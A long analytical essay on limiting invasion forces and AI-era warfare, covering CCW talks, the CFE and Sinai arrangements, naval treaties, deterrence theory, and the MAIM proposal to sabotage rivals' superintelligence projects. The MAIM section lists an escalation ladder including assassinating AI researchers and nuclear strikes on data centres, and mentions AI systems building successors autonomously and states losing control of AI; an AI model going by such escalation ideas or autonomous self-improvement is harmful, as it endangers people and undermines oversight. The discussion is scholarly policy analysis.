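The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to make the next decision. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen in 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Seven countries had asked for a draft in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) presents the UN votes on 29 October as a sign of strong support: 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and nine abstained. The United States,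 Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. However, the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. The Reuters report *'Killer robots'* (2026), which The News International published, puts the number of countries that wanted legally binding rules at around 100.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed Schialer's proposal, but by Thursday evening every operative part of it was in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. Løvold (2026), whose account *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* openly favours a treaty, reports that on Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" in stages and settled for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument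 "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone.

The conference finally told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. This mandate to write an instrument goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for "elements of an instrument". States have committed to two more years of drafting, but they have not agreed that the text will be binding or that it will prohibit anything, and any of the CCW's 128 parties can still block its adoption. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", which seems overstated.

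The majority could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty without them could still protect civilians by making a weapon disreputable and harder to buy, but limits on invasion forces are of little use if the states most able to invade don't join.

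### Armies that can defend but not attack

To limit invasion forces, states first have to agree which forces those are. In the 1980s, European researchers studied this problem under the name "non-offensive defence". NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had tank armies facing each other across Germany, and each alliance said its own army was defensive. The Danish peace researchers Anders Boserup and Bjørn Møller argued that the two sides could be safe without trusting each other if each could defend better than the other could attack.

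Two sides are both safe when each one's strength in defence exceeds the other's strength in attack. Suppose each side can defend with a strength of 100 and attack with 90. Neither can expect to win by starting a war. If each could attack with 120, their forces would still be equal, but whoever moved first would win. In this theory, arms control should therefore aim to keep attack weaker than defence rather than to make forces equal, and a state can give up attacking power on its own without becoming less safe.

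Under the theory, states can also escape the security dilemma by strengthening their defence without strengthening their attack. Suppose B has an attack of 90 and a defence of 100. If it buys tanks that add 20 to both, its attack rises to 110 and A is in danger. If B spends the same money on obstacles that add 20 only to its defence, A loses only the chance to invade B.

Few weapons add only to defence, so the theorists designed whole armies to do this. The West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed covering the country with small teams of soldiers, which would offer no large target. Each team would defend a few square kilometres with anti-tank missiles. Lutz Unterseher's group added armoured units that would move within such a network like a spider in its web. They would depend on the network for fuel, ammunition and information, so they could counter-attack on home ground but could not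 go far beyond it.

Critics replied that a defender has to retake what it loses. If A seizes an island, B needs landing craft to recover it, and B could also use them to take someone else's island. A state that relies on distant allies has a similar problem, because an ally able to send an army to defend it could also use that army to invade. An attacker that knows its own territory is safe also risks less by attacking. These objections make a purely defensive army unattractive for many states, but they do not rule out reducing the forces most useful for a surprise attack.

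The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up part of the idea. In December 1988 he told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from its allies' territory. It would also withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly when advancing.

### Tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals

NATO and Warsaw Pact governments signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in November 1990. It limited five kinds of equipment that an army would need for a rapid invasion. Both alliances had the same ceiling, and no country could hold more than about two-thirds to three-quarters of its alliance's share.

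| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The treaty also capped ground equipment in nested zones around Germany. In the central zone, each alliance could keep only 7,500 tanks with active units, so it could not mass its whole army at the front without visibly breaking the treaty. A separate limit of 4,700 tanks covered the northern and southern flanks, including Russia's north-west and the Caucasus. The treaty set no zones for aircraft and helicopters, because they can cross a continent in hours.

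The parties had 40 months to reach the ceilings and by the end of 1995 had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 items, often while inspectors from the other side watched. Each government declared its equipment every year, unit by unit and site by site. Inspectors gave at least 36 hours' notice of their arrival in the country, but named the declared site they wanted to see only after they had landed. The host had to let them inspect that site but could refuse a request to look elsewhere. Inspectors also had no right to enter rooms or containers with doors less than two metres wide, since no tank would fit through one. Inspectors carried out more than 4,000 inspections over the life of the treaty.

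The Soviet Union tried to get around the limits at the start. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It then transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that they did not count toward the limits. The other parties objected and delayed ratification. In 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the divisions and to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals. The evasion failed because the other parties could see it in the declared numbers and because Gorbachev still wanted the treaty.

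The later problems of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe were political. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members then joined NATO, so the treaty's balance between two alliances no longer fit Europe. Russia wanted more armour in the Caucasus for its war in Chechnya, and in 1996 the parties redrew the flank zone to allow this. In 1999 they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova as it had promised. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and invaded Georgia eight months later. Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it.

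The CFE Treaty made a surprise attack across Germany much harder at a time when both sides had begun to lose interest in launching one. It was not designed to protect one former Soviet republic from another. When those republics divided the Soviet allowance in 1992, Russia received 6,400 tanks and Ukraine 4,080. Both could comply and Russia would still be much stronger. New ceilings would have to suit each pair of likely enemies, and the parties would need a way to revise them when alliances change.

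### Distance in the Sinai

The limits between Egypt and Israel have lasted longer. The two countries fought over the Sinai peninsula in 1956, 1967 and 1973, and under their peace treaty of 1979 Israel returned all of it. The treaty divides the border region into four zones:

- Zone A, next to the Suez Canal, where Egypt may keep one mechanised division with up to 22,000 personnel, 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces and 480 armoured personnel vehicles;
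- Zone B, in the middle of the peninsula, for four battalions of lightly armed Egyptian border troops, up to 4,000 in all;
- Zone C, along the Israeli border, for Egyptian police and international observers;
- Zone D, a strip a few kilometres wide on the Israeli side, for up to 4,000 soldiers with 180 armoured personnel vehicles but no tanks or artillery.

An Egyptian armoured force would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of open desert to reach Israel, which would give Israel time to call up its reserves. The limits barely restrict the total size of either army.

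Egypt and Israel had tested the arrangement before they made peace. Under an interim agreement in 1975, each ran a surveillance station near the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes through western Sinai. American civilians supervised both stations and operated fields of unattended sensors that detected the vibration, sound or heat of passing vehicles. The civilians reported their findings to both sides, so neither had to rely on the other's word. The peace treaty kept early-warning systems but confined Egypt's to Zone A and Israel's to Zone D.

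An independent body, the Multinational Force and Observers, has monitored the zones since 1982. It staffs checkpoints and observation posts, checks compliance at least twice a month and must respond within 48 hours to either side's request for an extra check. No single government can send it away. This corrects a weakness exposed in May 1967, when Egypt told UN peacekeepers to leave the Sinai and war followed within about three weeks.

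The treaty has survived partly because both sides got what they most wanted. Egypt recovered its land, Israel gained warning time, and both have received large amounts of American aid. Israel has also agreed, when necessary, to let Egypt bring in far more troops and heavy weapons than the original limits allow, to fight Islamist militants. Since the Gaza war began in 2023, each government has accused the other of exceeding what they agreed, but they have not gone to war. Sensors and observers have been enough to keep the peace between two states that prefer the existing border but still fear a surprise attack, though they could not have stopped an Egypt determined to recover occupied territory.

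### Battleships and their substitutes

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows what happens when governments cap the total of one weapon but not of its substitutes. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing to scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including some still under construction. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States to keep 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit new ones to 35,000 tons each.

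Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage but settled for 60, after American codebreakers read a telegram allowing its delegates to accept that figure. The demand made sense for defence, because naval planners of the time reckoned that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every thousand miles it sailed from base. Hawaii is about 3,400 nautical miles from Japan, so an American fleet with a strength of 5 would arrive with 5 × 0.9^3.4, or about 3.5. A Japanese fleet of 3.5 (70 per cent) would match it, and a fleet of 3 (60 per cent) would fall slightly short. To make up some of the difference, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their western Pacific islands. Neither fleet could then easily attack the other at home, which is close to Boserup's condition for safety.

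Navies soon shifted their spending to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, so cruisers built to those limits became standard. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruiser fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan.

The naval treaties did not provide for inspections. Governments sent one another the dimensions of their new ships, and some of the figures were false. Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. In 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into dock at Gibraltar, where the British could see that it was too heavy.

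This cheating damaged the treaty less than Japanese resentment did. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and after the conquest of Manchuria Japan wanted a fleet that could keep the United States out of Asia. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The notice period had at least given the other navies a warning, which a secret breach would not have done.

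### A version for drones and ground robots

A modern agreement could combine the Sinai's border zones with CFE-style ceilings. Suppose A and B agree to limit the weapons and forces an invasion would need within 100 kilometres of their border on each side. Each could still arm itself heavily against attack. The terms, and the most obvious ways round them, could look something like this.

| Item | Possible rule | Way round it |
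|---|---|---|
| Long-range strike drones | A low national ceiling | Moving short-range drones close to their targets by truck |
| Armed ground robots | A few hundred in the band, the rest in distant storage | Fitting guns to supply robots |
| Bridging equipment, landing craft, heavy transport | Only small numbers in the band | Taking over civilian lorries and ferries |
| Ammunition, batteries and small attack drones | A few days' supply in the band | Hidden stocks and fast production |
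| Short-range interceptor drones | Free, if launched from behind a set line | Changing the warhead, or covering an advance |
| Fixed sensors | Free | Using their data to guide strikes |
| Anti-vehicle mines on a state's own soil | Free | Scattering mines behind the enemy's troops |

Ground robots and their transport should have the tightest limits, because an invader has to hold territory as well as bombard it. If A needed 2,000 armed robots to take the province and could keep only 300 in the band, it would first have to bring up another 1,700 by road or rail. B could use the days this took to lay mines and move its own forces. The limit would work even if A were much larger than B, as long as B could see the movement and responded.

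Small drones are far harder to limit by number. Ukraine's factories make them by the million. A country that made four million a year would produce about 11,000 a day, so it could exceed a national ceiling of 20,000 in two days, whereas replacing a scrapped tank takes months. A national ceiling on small drones would therefore constrain a country very little, but a ceiling on local stocks would still force an attacker to move supplies forward before it could sustain an offensive.

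The border band also does little about long-range drones, since even a slow propeller-driven drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour crosses 100 kilometres in about 32 minutes. Range alone can't define which drones to limit. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at their bases. Ukraine was the defender in that war, and it has also used long-range drones against Russian refineries and depots. A complete ban would prevent the next victim of an invasion from making such attacks, so a low limit seems better.

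Where interceptors are launched from could matter more than their type. An interceptor with a range of 20 kilometres, launched from the border, can protect troops 20 kilometres inside the neighbour's territory. Launched from 15 kilometres back, it still covers all the ground up to the border but reaches only 5 kilometres beyond it. A rule keeping launchers that far back would hardly burden the defender in peacetime, but soldiers could move them forward in an hour during a crisis.

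A weapon usually classed as defensive made the first stage of Egypt's 1973 offensive possible. Anti-aircraft missiles on the west bank of the Suez Canal protected Egyptian troops against the Israeli air force when they crossed the canal. On 14 October, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the missiles' cover, and Egypt lost more than 200 of them in a day. The 1979 treaty accordingly allows Egypt only light, individually operated anti-aircraft missiles in Zone A.

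Mines raise a similar difficulty, because an attacker can scatter them to block the defender's reinforcements. The agreement could leave buried anti-vehicle mines unrestricted and limit the rockets and drones that scatter mines at a distance. It should not cover anti-personnel mines, because most states have already banned them by treaty. Several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn from that treaty, however.

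Attack and defence are hardest to distinguish when the same machine can be converted from one use to another. A mechanic with the right mounting might turn a Ukrainian supply robot into an armed one in an afternoon. The CFE negotiators faced a similar problem with vehicles that looked like armoured personnel carriers but served as ambulances or command posts. They did not count these "look-alikes" towards the treaty's limits, but required governments to declare them and let inspectors look inside. A robot treaty could do the same, or it could count every chassis strong enough to carry a heavy weapon. The second rule would be easier to check, but it would also restrict the machines that bring soldiers food and carry out the wounded.

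## Relying on deterrence instead of agreements

A rule about counting robots matters only if governments keep it. Realist scholars of international relations, who explain war and peace mainly by how power is distributed among states, doubt that governments will do so when the rule keeps them from something they badly want. Realists think a state leaves its neighbours alone when it expects that an attack would fail or that it would lose more than it gained. If they are right, states can end invasion by making sure that attackers wouldn't benefit from it, and a treaty adds little.

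### What realists think a treaty does

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) starts from five assumptions about states. They have no authority above them. Each has some ability to hurt the others. None can be certain what another intends, because intentions can change quickly. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so, though they sometimes miscalculate. Under these assumptions, even a state with no aggressive aims has reason to distrust any bargain that could leave a rival stronger.

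Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, but argues that the rules they negotiate reflect the interests of the great powers and matter "only on the margins". The strategist Colin Gray was more critical of arms control. Bauer summarises his view as a paradox: arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can have it. Trachtenberg (2025) defends Gray's view in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* and argues that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

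The treaties of the last century fit this view fairly well. Japan left the naval treaties when it wanted a larger navy than they allowed, and the limits on tanks in Europe failed once the two alliances that had agreed on them no longer opposed each other. The 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel fits less well. Both countries preferred peace by then, as a realist would expect, but the treaty also reduced what a surprise attack could achieve, because the demilitarised Sinai gave Israel warning of an attack without its having to occupy the peninsula.

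### Making an attack fail, or making it hurt

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm in return. Suppose B holds the whole of the disputed province and concedes nothing, so that attacking is worth 50 to A, as before. If B's defences cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2 and raise its losses from 10 to 25, the attack is worth −5 and A is deterred. Punishment doesn't change A's chance of winning. But if B could destroy cities worth 1,000 to A in response, any chance above 5 per cent that it would do so would outweigh A's gain of 50.

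Estonia is attempting denial. It has about 1.4 million people and plans to build up to 600 bunkers, along with anti-tank ditches, on its roughly 300-kilometre border with Russia. It is also developing a "drone wall" with its neighbours, a chain of sensors, patrol drones and anti-drone weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground and expose itself.

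A defence like Estonia's does not depend on whether a government will have the nerve to carry out a threat. But the defender has to pay for it in advance, as Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation points out in the same volume, and the attacker can look for any remaining gap. Mueller also notes that denial fails when a state would lose almost nothing by attacking, since it may then try even at very poor odds. A state that loses a patrol of robots on an islet loses money but no soldiers, so denial may work less well against small uncrewed raids than against armoured divisions. Estonia also could not hold off the whole Russian army alone for long, and its defences are partly meant to give its NATO allies time to help.

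North Korea relies on the threat of punishment. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, but North Korea now needs no ally to deter an invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this helps little because it could not be sure of destroying all of North Korea's. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

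Automated armies do not obviously change this. An attacker could invade a nuclear state safely only by destroying its whole arsenal at once or intercepting everything the defender launched. A surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of a 60-warhead arsenal would leave three warheads. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could give leaders confidence in such an attack, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also deploy more decoys, hide its submarines better or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities beforehand. Fearon concedes that states that feared for their arsenals might take dangerous measures to protect them.

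### When small attacks become safer

In the 1960s the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides know that all-out war would ruin them, neither will want to start one over a small attack, so small attacks become safer to make.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that A could seize an island worth 5 at a cost of 1. In principle, a 0.4 per cent chance of losing cities worth 1,000 would be enough to deter A. But if A also has nuclear weapons, B would risk the destruction of its own cities by carrying out the threat over an island, so A may reasonably put the chance at zero. The same threat can be believable when the whole province is at stake.

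India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants had crossed the line of control in Kashmir and occupied the heights above Kargil. India fought for two months to push them out, but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line and did not invade Pakistan. Contrary to Snyder's paradox, the political scientist S. Paul Kapur thinks Pakistan took the risk because escalation was a real danger, which restrained India's larger army and brought in foreign mediators. On either account, nuclear weapons may have kept the war small, but they did not prevent it.

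Limited attacks can also grow from one crisis to the next. After an attack on its soldiers in 2016, India raided targets just across the Line of Control. In 2019 it answered a bombing with an air strike inside Pakistan itself. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days and hit each other's air bases. In both 2019 and 2025, leaders had seen the previous round stay limited and were willing to go further.

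If deterrence stopped only invasion, states would probably go on using sabotage, proxies, cyber operations and seizures of places too small to be worth a war. This looks much like the coexistence bargain, except that nobody has agreed to it and states learn its limits by testing them. In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Neither side treated the incident as the start of a war, though neither could have been sure how the other would react.

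A realist might answer that a precise limit invites rivals to go right up to it. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its incursions would go unpunished. Vagueness can deter, but it also makes honest mistakes more likely, and those mistakes do more harm when the stakes are higher.

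### Sabotaging a rival's bid for AI dominance

The stakes would be far higher if AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage the project of any rival that came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons nobody could resist, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The three argued that the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying to build it, and they called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

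The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before its owner can use the result, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that this makes it unnecessary to know who carried out the sabotage. They think AI projects are easy targets for now, because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and most laboratories have poor security.

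The possible responses form a ladder, which Delaney sets out from the mildest to the most extreme:

- cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of AI models;
- covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage power supplies;
- repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
- tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets;
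- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, to wreck electronics across a continent.

A state would start with milder measures, so that its rival could see that it was serious and negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss beforehand what would provoke them. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and build their own successors. They also favour inspections and want governments to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would regard as a drastic escalation.

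Delaney considers the case in which the United States is ahead and China feels threatened. The threat then works only if three things are true. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if America reaches superintelligence alone, and Delaney puts the chance that it does at 70 per cent. It must then be willing and able to delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Together, these give the threat about a 25 per cent chance of working. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat can be likely to fail even when each step is more likely than not to succeed.

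Detection is an obvious difficulty. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rivals can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost far less than its American competitors. A false alarm is just as possible. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, and Washington might attack because it mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence.

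Even a correct warning could come too late. The researcher David Abecassis suggests that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. But in a slower transition, AI can take over research gradually, so a government may never be able to identify a moment when its rival crossed the line.

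Sabotage also may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is destroyed. Suppose the project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. Even if rivals stop four projects in five, trying yields 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while not trying yields 0. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify harsher measures.

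Those harsher measures could start a war. Mazarr, also at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The milder measures may therefore be too weak to stop a determined state, while the harsher ones are too dangerous for the threat to be believable. Mazarr adds that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a readiness to do so.

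Hendrycks and Khoja think such critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states into sabotage even without a doctrine for it. They have a point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds that both an unrestrained race and deterrence raise the risk of escalation, though it expects deterrence to be only temporary as hardware and algorithms improve. Still, a government that has publicly threatened sabotage has less freedom to wait when the evidence is unclear.

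Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and make their data centres and societies hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage attack. This is deterrence by denial, and it conflicts with MAIM. A heavily protected data centre would improve safety under Mazarr's proposal, but under MAIM it could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

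### Preventive war over an AI lead

A state that feared falling too far behind might go beyond sabotage and start a preventive war, fighting now because it expected to be worse off later. A large AI lead would make the commitment problem especially severe, since other states could no longer punish an overwhelmingly strong country for breaking its promises. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country which reached superintelligence alone would become that strong above 50 per cent. A reader who had studied the same question replied that it was below 10 per cent, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to rule out.

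This disagreement affects whether B has reason to attack, as the example of the disputed province shows. If nuclear retaliation raises the total cost of the war from 20 to 1,000, B cannot justify a preventive attack over a province worth 100. But if B believes its survival is at stake, and values that at 5,000, a rise of more than 0.2 in A's chance of winning would be enough to justify one. Fearon's argument that a nuclear state can survive coming second in AI is therefore also an argument against attacking the state that is ahead, provided the weaker state's leaders believe it.

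Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This reverses the usual fear, but it makes some sense, because a state that already has AGI may have both the means to attack and a lead to protect. A state that is behind may have a better option than attacking. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans develop AGI first, steal what it could and then put the technology to better use.

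### What deterrence leaves out

Even successful deterrence costs money every year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2024, and a state that relies on deterrence alone has no assurance that its rivals will stop buying weapons. Even Bernard Brodie, one of the founders of nuclear deterrence theory, saw saving money as a good reason for arms control. According to the Stimson Center, he thought the probability of war between the superpowers was "extremely low" and doubted that arms control could do much about it. Realists can reply that a war costs far more than an army, and that a state can threaten punishment without matching its rival's weapons, as North Korea does with an arsenal that is a small fraction of America's.

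States without strong allies or nuclear weapons get much less from deterrence. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, and realists regard Russia's breach as evidence that a weak state should rely on weapons rather than agreements. This is a strong argument against offering such a state only a treaty, but it is much worse as general advice. Ukraine did not control the launch codes and would have faced heavy pressure from Moscow and Washington if it had tried to keep the weapons. If every vulnerable state built nuclear weapons, many more governments would have to avoid mistakes in a crisis.

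Deterrence handles mistakes worst, because a threat can discourage a decision to attack but can't prevent a sensor error. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Mueller replies that the historical evidence is strongly against wars starting by accident, since somebody always has to decide to fight. That record is reassuring, but it comes from crises in which people like Petrov had at least a few minutes to doubt their machines. Realists need not oppose agreements that preserve that time. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they kept it because neither wanted an unintended war.

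## Handing enforcement to machines or to a world authority

Under deterrence, each state decides for itself whether a rival has attacked and how to respond. A more ambitious idea is to put an enforcer above the states, strong enough to punish any of them. Rivals could then rely on each other's promises, much as companies rely on contracts, because both would know that the punishment for a breach would outweigh the gain. American and Soviet officials negotiated over such plans in 1946 and 1961. Some people who study AI now think machines could enforce agreements without a world government, though Christiano expects something like one in the very long run.

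### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its State Department asked a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how to stop a race to build more. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the experts thought inspectors alone could not do it, and wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would have a large lead if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

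Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, adopted much of this plan and added penalties for violations. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech presenting it. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as seizing one of the authority's plants, and he insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". A state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which he thought left too little time for debate.

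The example of the disputed province shows why Baruch cared about the veto. Suppose A has agreed to the 65–35 split, and its chance of winning a war then rises to 0.9. War is now worth 80 to A, so breaking the agreement would gain it 15. A penalty of 60 would deter A if A thought the penalty more than 25 per cent likely. If A can veto the penalty, that likelihood is zero, and a penalty of any size would fail to deter it.

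The Baruch Plan would eventually have left no state with atomic bombs. The United States would have disposed of its bombs once the controls worked, and the authority would have had the sole right to study atomic explosives, so that it knew enough to catch violators. But Baruch proposed no international army to enforce punishments. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think the veto was probably worthless, since only a threat of war could have stopped a great power that broke the agreement.

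The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until late in the process. The Americans could have abandoned the plan halfway and lost little. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first destroy all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

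In December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved it. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in an advantage for the other side. The Truman administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda.

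### Disarming every state

In September 1961, a month after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle to abolish national armies. The United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) lists the eight principles that the American John McCloy and the Soviet Valerian Zorin negotiated. Each state would keep only the non-nuclear forces it needed for order at home, and would supply troops to a UN peace force able to "deter or suppress" any illegal use of arms.

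McCloy and Zorin tried to avoid the quarrel of 1946 over who would disarm first. Disarmament would happen in stages, each with a time limit, and no stage could give any state a military advantage. The next stage would begin only after a review confirmed that every state had finished the last one. An international disarmament organisation would send inspectors anywhere they needed to go, and no government could veto a visit.

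According to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*, Zorin accepted all but one sentence of the American draft. That sentence would have let inspectors check the forces that states kept, as well as the weapons they destroyed. Moscow regarded this as spying. But the sentence mattered because a hidden weapon gives a state a bigger advantage as the declared ones disappear. If each side declares 1,000 missiles and one hides another 50, it has 5 per cent more than its rival, but if each declares only 50, the same hidden missiles give it twice as many.

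Poland's delegate warned a United Nations committee that year not to overestimate general principles, since everything depended on turning them into a treaty. An eighteen-nation committee began work on the treaty in Geneva in March 1962, with rival American and Soviet drafts, but never finished. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, blames the insecurity and nationalism of states, and thinks that the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War made people forget the idea. The missing sentence suggests that the idea was already in trouble before these events.

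Baratta's main subject is a more complete design, which the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published in 1958 as *World Peace through World Law*. They wanted to disarm every state over ten years and leave a world peace force as the only army. The world's people would elect the UN General Assembly, which would control the force through an executive council that replaced the Security Council. A tribunal would propose settlements for political disputes, and the Assembly could make them binding by a four-fifths vote. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government. Under this plan, Baratta writes, states "could coexist and compete without the arbiter of war".

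A world army could itself become a conqueror, so Clark and Sohn gave much thought to preventing any one country from taking it over. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) updated their scheme in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*. No country could supply more than 5 per cent of the troops or of the officers in any branch. In a force of 800,000, that would be 40,000 people. No unit of more than a hundred could come from a single country, and the force would divide its bases among 11 to 20 regions, with no more than a tenth of its strength in any of them. It would cost about $21 a year for each person on Earth, compared with the $234 the three calculate for existing armies.

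The updated force would have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which would make it less frightening but also less able to deal with a state that had secretly kept a few bombs. Clark and Sohn's plan never came close to adoption, partly because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and each would have had to agree to give up its veto and then its army.

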